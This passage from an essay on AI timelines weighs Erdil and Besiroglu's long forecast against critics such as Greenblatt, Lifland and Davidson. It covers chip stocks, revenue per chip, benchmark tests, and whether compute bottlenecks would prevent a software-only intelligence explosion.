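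On Erdil's figures, one H100 is about equal to one brain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this stock tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year from the start of 2026, it would reach 190 million in 2028 and eight billion in 2031. If it only doubled each year, it would reach those totals in 2029 and 2035. These projections don't account for whether AI will have the necessary abilities, or for the many chips that will be busy with other work. Even so, on these dates, Erdil's principle, applied to remote workers alone, gives little reason to expect a wait of twenty years.

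### Revenue per chip

Erdil also argues from AI revenue in early 2025. The industry probably had revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year and chips equivalent to a few million H100s, which works out to about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent. That is close to the world's economic output per person, and it had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had improved dramatically. He concludes that AI is not yet far more productive than people for the compute it uses, and he would not be surprised if revenue per H100 equivalent fell by 2030.

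Greenblatt replied that this may show only that a market for chips exists. An H100's worth of compute rented for about $2 an hour, or $17,500 a year. If anyone can rent a chip at that price, competition will tend to keep the revenue from using it near that level, however valuable the work is to the customer. The objection is strong because it explains how revenue per chip could stay flat while the models improved.

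The industry's average revenue per H100 equivalent has probably fallen, as Erdil thought it might. At the start of 2026, the industry would have needed revenue of $150 billion a year to earn $10,000 for each of 15 million H100 equivalents. When Erdil's essay appeared, Greenblatt put AI companies' revenue at an annual rate of about $20 billion, tripling each year. At that pace, it would still have been below $60 billion at the start of 2026.

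Annual revenue per H100 equivalent may have risen at Anthropic. Suppose that in August 2026 the company had as much compute as OpenAI would have had if its compute had kept quadrupling each year, about 4 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion that quarter would then come to about $17,000 per H100 equivalent. This is a rough guess because it divides Anthropic's revenue by a projection of OpenAI's compute.

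### Whether fast AIs would come first

Greenblatt's broader criticism is that Erdil leaves out AIs far faster and smarter than any person. To support this, Greenblatt asked readers to imagine a world in which everyone thinks 50 times more slowly and the cleverest person is only as clever as today's average. He thinks technology would advance much more slowly in that world, and that hundreds of thousands of brilliant AIs running at 50 times human speed would make it advance much faster in ours.

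Such AIs need not use more compute per thought than Erdil assumes. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that one second of an AI researcher's thinking takes a fifth of a second on an H100, while one second of a human brain's thinking takes the equivalent of between a tenth of a second and a full second. They disagree with Erdil about how people would use the compute. Companies could already pay more to run some models over ten times faster, and Greenblatt expects them to do so first where speed is most valuable, such as in AI research. If so, AI would have been far beyond human ability in some fields for a while by the time it could do every remote job.

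Greenblatt suspected that Erdil would deny that slowing everyone down made much difference. Another commenter doubted this, and read the essay as claiming only that AIs will not be much faster or smarter than people when they first automate all remote work. The commenter's reading seems right, because Erdil also expects explosive growth after that point, which would make little sense if more and faster workers did not speed up technology. Greenblatt agreed that guessing at Erdil's views was not very productive. His point about the fields where companies would use fast AIs first depends instead on whether those fields can advance quickly while the rest of the economy, including chip production, does not.

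### The tests that Erdil and Besiroglu named

Patel asked what would persuade his guests that AI already had the last big ability it needed. Besiroglu said he would change his view substantially if an AI could finish an arbitrary video game from the online shop Steam that was released after the AI's training ended and had no guides online. Patel brought up an experiment in which Claude played Pokémon Red. Erdil answered that the internet is full of advice on that game. Claude could probably have told a player how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, yet it got stuck there for 48 hours.

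According to Epoch AI, agents were much better at Pokémon by February 2026 than a year earlier. This shows progress at turning knowledge into action, but it cannot settle Besiroglu's test because AI has been trained on so much text about Pokémon. In 2025, Mowshowitz thought AI was not far from playing an unfamiliar turn-based game and that real-time games would take a bit longer.

Booking a flight was a much easier test, and Mowshowitz said he had already seen OpenAI's Operator do it when the podcast came out. A few successful bookings don't show that an agent is reliable enough to use unsupervised, and the failures with Substack ten months later are a reason for doubt. But Erdil had said in advance that he would learn little from an agent passing this test.

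The last test was mathematics. In April 2025 Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician. He said the concept could be small, the sort of thing one might read about in a Sunday magazine. Patel pointed out that reasoning models had existed for only six months. Besiroglu thought that was long enough, because the models had written far more mathematics than any person could.

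OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has since proved a conjecture that Paul Erdős and two other Hungarian mathematicians posed in 1966. The conjecture concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. A mathematician who had worked on the problem for many years found the proof surprising because it avoided a move from analysis to probability that had been implicit in all work on the subject since 1935. The proof is hard to reconcile with Erdil's remark that reasoning models are usually not creative.

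GPT-5.4 Pro's proof is weaker evidence against a long forecast than it may seem, because Erdil's 2024 essay had already named the abstract parts of mathematics among the first things AI would automate. Proving a conjecture also doesn't necessarily require a new concept. The model found a new way to prove a result about primitive sets, while Erdil was asking for a concept like the primitive set itself.

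## Whether automated AI research would speed up without more computing power

AI research is the field most likely to pull ahead of the rest of the economy with the help of fast AIs. AIs that kept improving AI software on a nearly fixed stock of chips might set off a runaway speed-up known as a software-only singularity. Erdil thinks this is unlikely, but many forecasts with shorter timelines rely on something like it.

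Patel described the argument to his guests, starting from the assumption that AIs can do the work of improving AI software. Much of that work is writing faster low-level code, building training environments and finding better optimizers, rather than inventing new kinds of model, and many AIs can do it at the same time. Each gain in efficiency would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. It would also reduce the compute needed for experiments. Training a model as good as GPT-4, for example, takes less compute than it used to. More researchers running more experiments would then find further gains.

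Besiroglu accepted this as a decent way to think about the problem, but ideas also get harder to find. Suppose AIs double the total amount of research ever done on AI software. If efficiency more than doubles as a result, the company can run more than twice as many AI researchers, the next doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If efficiency less than doubles, each doubling of research takes longer than the last. Besiroglu and his colleagues had estimated how much efficiency improves with research for several kinds of software, including language models, computer vision and programs that solve logic problems. The results were too ambiguous to show whether progress would accelerate or continue at a steady exponential rate.

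A newer estimate is just as close to the threshold for a software explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research each chip yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion to occur. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people set a ceiling on research, however much compute a company has. If only the range of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the total research done so far brings about 3.45 doublings of the ceiling, but only about 1.07 doublings of the research that each chip yields (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). A software explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

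That figure does not account for any shortage of compute for experiments. It is close to what Erdil would expect if his objections were wrong, so most of the disagreement is about whether those objections hold.

### Whether AI research is easier to automate than other work

Erdil argued that a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because researchers work from vague instructions in very large code bases. Besiroglu added that researchers must also judge which ideas will make later progress possible. He thought AI was much worse at this than at solving problems already isolated from their messy context.

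Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports this view with a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. It classifies six of them as achievable through abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so the example is weak evidence about AI research.

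Lifland largely agreed with Erdil about how hard AI research is to automate. He still expects it to be automated before other remote work, because AI companies will try to automate it first and have more data and expertise about it than about other fields. This is a good answer because Erdil's argument requires both to be automated at about the same time, and equal difficulty does not guarantee that when companies put much more effort into one of them.

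In the Redwood Research post on large software tasks, Greenblatt describes asking AI agents in early 2026 to improve something in AI development that people had already optimized well. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thinks this kind of judgment is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out work.

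He nevertheless raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. AIs had done far better than he expected on large programming tasks with results that are easy to check. Most AI research is harder to check because testing an idea may take an expensive training run and interpreting the result may take judgment. He therefore expected very high performance on easily checked tasks to bring only a moderate speed-up before something else limited companies' progress.

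### Why experiments might hold AI researchers back

Even AIs that could do all of AI research would need chips for their experiments. Besiroglu argued on the podcast that software progress has closely followed hardware progress. Traditional software became about 30% more efficient each year, roughly the same rate as chips. AI software did the same until the deep learning era, when its progress and the growth of compute both accelerated. Epoch AI estimates that both grow around three- to fourfold a year.

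Besiroglu also pointed out that advances tend to come from labs with many chips rather than from universities, and that several of the most important were ways to use chips better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made better use of chips working in parallel. FlashAttention made a central operation of the transformer more efficient, and the Chinchilla scaling law showed how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data.

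Patel doubted that the correlation was causal. He said OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute, and Anthropic was doing something similar to OpenAI. Erdil replied that this fits his view. If progress needs both good researchers and compute, a shortage of either can hold a lab back, and a badly run lab will waste its chips. Erdil is right, but Besiroglu's evidence also fits the opposing view, because the investment that paid for more chips also paid for more researchers.

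Patel then cited an informal survey in which Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much they would achieve with a thirtieth of their compute. Kokotajlo chose that fraction because he assumed AIs would work 30 times faster than people, and so would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. Patel gave two inconsistent versions of the result. He first said that researchers would make a third of their normal progress, and then that a tenth of the compute would reduce progress by a third. If the first version is right, AIs that work 30 times faster would achieve a third as much per hour, and research would speed up tenfold.

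Erdil's reply, which applies to either version, is that a researcher who loses most of their compute still benefits from what everyone else discovers with theirs, so the answers are weak evidence about an industry where everyone is short of compute. Besiroglu said that some labs give teams different amounts of compute and staff, but that none had published the results, and that even those differences would probably be too small to settle the question.

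### Putting numbers on the bottleneck

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula called a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. With equal weights, it is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, C is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of only one raises Y by less and less.

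Suppose compute stays fixed and AI multiplies research labour by 1,000. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and Y is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or almost exactly 2. Even unlimited labour could not push it past 2. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | about 30 |
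| 0.9 | 17 | about 500 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI uses the example of 0.7, which comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concludes that a software-only singularity would peter out before efficiency improved tenfold. Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, but he thinks the figure for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

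The estimates usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers have options that a washing-machine factory lacks, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. Davidson finds it implausible that even unlimited superhuman research would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and so rejects a value of 0.7. This judgment is informed by conversations with AI researchers, but Davidson allows that a sceptic could simply reject it.

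Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite the compute bottleneck, defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without new hardware. That gain equals eight to ten years of software progress at the three- to fourfold annual rate that Epoch AI reports. Erdil's estimate of about 10% is for a much milder event, but it also accounts for the chance that AI cannot do the research in time. Davidson was unsure whether the two sides disagreed about the overall conclusion.

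Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. Their other model counts the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. It gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more of these experiments.

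These results cover nearly every position in the dispute, and the data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that that model's estimate could be badly wrong.

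### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Without good data, Greenblatt and Lifland try to get at the answer by imagining three companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading AI companies | Roughly as at those companies today | Among the world's best |
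| Compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is like a future AI company with human staff. SlowCorp is the same company with far less research labour, and AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times faster than people, and so do 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If losing that much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining even more should speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is a 20-fold speedup.

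The obvious objection is that cutting labour may slow progress far more than adding labour speeds it up. A farmer who loses most of their water loses most of their wheat, but a hundred times the usual water adds little to the harvest. Likewise, in the CES formula with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour 250-fold, as at SlowCorp, slows progress about 125-fold, while raising labour 2,500-fold, as at AutomatedCorp, slightly less than doubles the rate of progress.

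Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's companies happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping. They point out that research compute had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that helped start the deep learning boom. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. These aliens could fit the same equal-weight formula to their own companies and wrongly conclude that researchers as fast as ours would hardly help.

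One reason to expect a balance between staff and chips is that companies choose how much to spend on each. But they can't hire people who think 50 times faster, so their spending isn't evidence of how much such speed would be worth.

A commenter on the piece pointed out a different asymmetry. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per employee but uses methods developed when that ratio was far lower. It would struggle partly because it had no time to adapt, whereas a company that had always had so few people for its computing power would have automated much more of its experimental work. This weakens the tenfold minimum, since some of SlowCorp's loss has no matching gain at AutomatedCorp.

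The harder objection is that researchers may have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. Some ideas help small models but fail in big ones, and it is doubtful that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2. If researchers do need tests that large, better software doesn't let them run more, because companies use the gains to make the largest models more powerful. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow.

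Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could focus on smaller models. Training with about a thousandth of the compute would set it back by a little over four years of software progress. At 20 times the normal speed, it could make that up in under three months, if progress on smaller models were that fast and still produced AI good enough to continue the research.

With 2,500 times as much labour, the CES formula gives a speed-up of about 22-fold at an elasticity of 0.9 and less than 5-fold at 0.7. Kokotajlo's model, which he described to Patel, assumes a 25-fold speed-up for the fully automated stage, with research judgment and compute as the remaining bottlenecks. Both sides therefore accept that compute will limit AI researchers. They disagree about the elasticity, which nobody has measured to within 0.2.

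### Broad automation instead

Erdil and Besiroglu expect acceleration to come from AI that does ordinary work across the economy. Epoch AI estimates that research and development spending accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. The most valuable use of AI is therefore to automate ordinary jobs, and the much larger economy that results could pay for the chips, power and data that AI research needs. Erdil told Patel that the feedback loop becomes much stronger once hardware grows along with software, and stronger still with more real-world data.

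Even if this is right about where most of the value lies, AI research could still be automated first. An AI company will automate its own research if that is worth the compute it uses, even if another use would add more to GDP. Erdil agreed that a self-sustaining loop could in principle be much smaller than the world economy, but doubted that a small one would be efficient.

### AI research in 2026

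In April 2025 Patel told his guests about an AI researcher who said that AI models saved four to eight hours a week on familiar work and 24 to 36 hours on unfamiliar work. Erdil doubted such claims because the data he had seen did not show that much acceleration. The evidence was stronger a year later, when Clark (2026) judged in *Automating AI Research* that AI had become good enough at writing, testing and checking code to automate a major component of AI research and development. That fits Lifland's expectation that companies would target AI research early.

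The speed-ups so far are far below the 20-fold speed-up that Greenblatt guesses full automation would bring. He estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that AI tools made engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. If AI did a quarter of all research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.33 times faster, but it would go ten times faster if AI did nine tenths. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was that AI progress was about twice as fast as in the past. But Anthropic was also adding chips, so its experience cannot show how much research would speed up without them.

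Epoch AI had argued earlier that automating parts of research brings only marginal gains. Specialized software libraries, and then AI coding tools, took over much of the programming that research needs, and inventors produced many kinds of labour-saving laboratory equipment, but none of this set off an explosion of progress.

Erdil can cite this history as evidence that speeding up one part of a job achieves little. But it supports his objection about the breadth of a researcher's job better than his objection about compute, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not directly show how much research depends on experiments. AI may learn to do the rest of the job too, but a shortage of chips would still remain.

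### What an early date would imply

Patel had treated the date of AGI and the chance of a software-only singularity as independent questions until Besiroglu told him the chance would be "quite high" if AGI arrived in 2027.

Besiroglu's concession also links Erdil's doubts about a software-only singularity to his long timeline. If "quite high" means a 70% chance of such a singularity given AGI in 2027, then a 10% chance of one over the whole decade implies that the chance of AGI in 2027 is at most one in seven. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If "quite high" again means 70%, their estimate implies at least a 25–45% chance of a software-only singularity.
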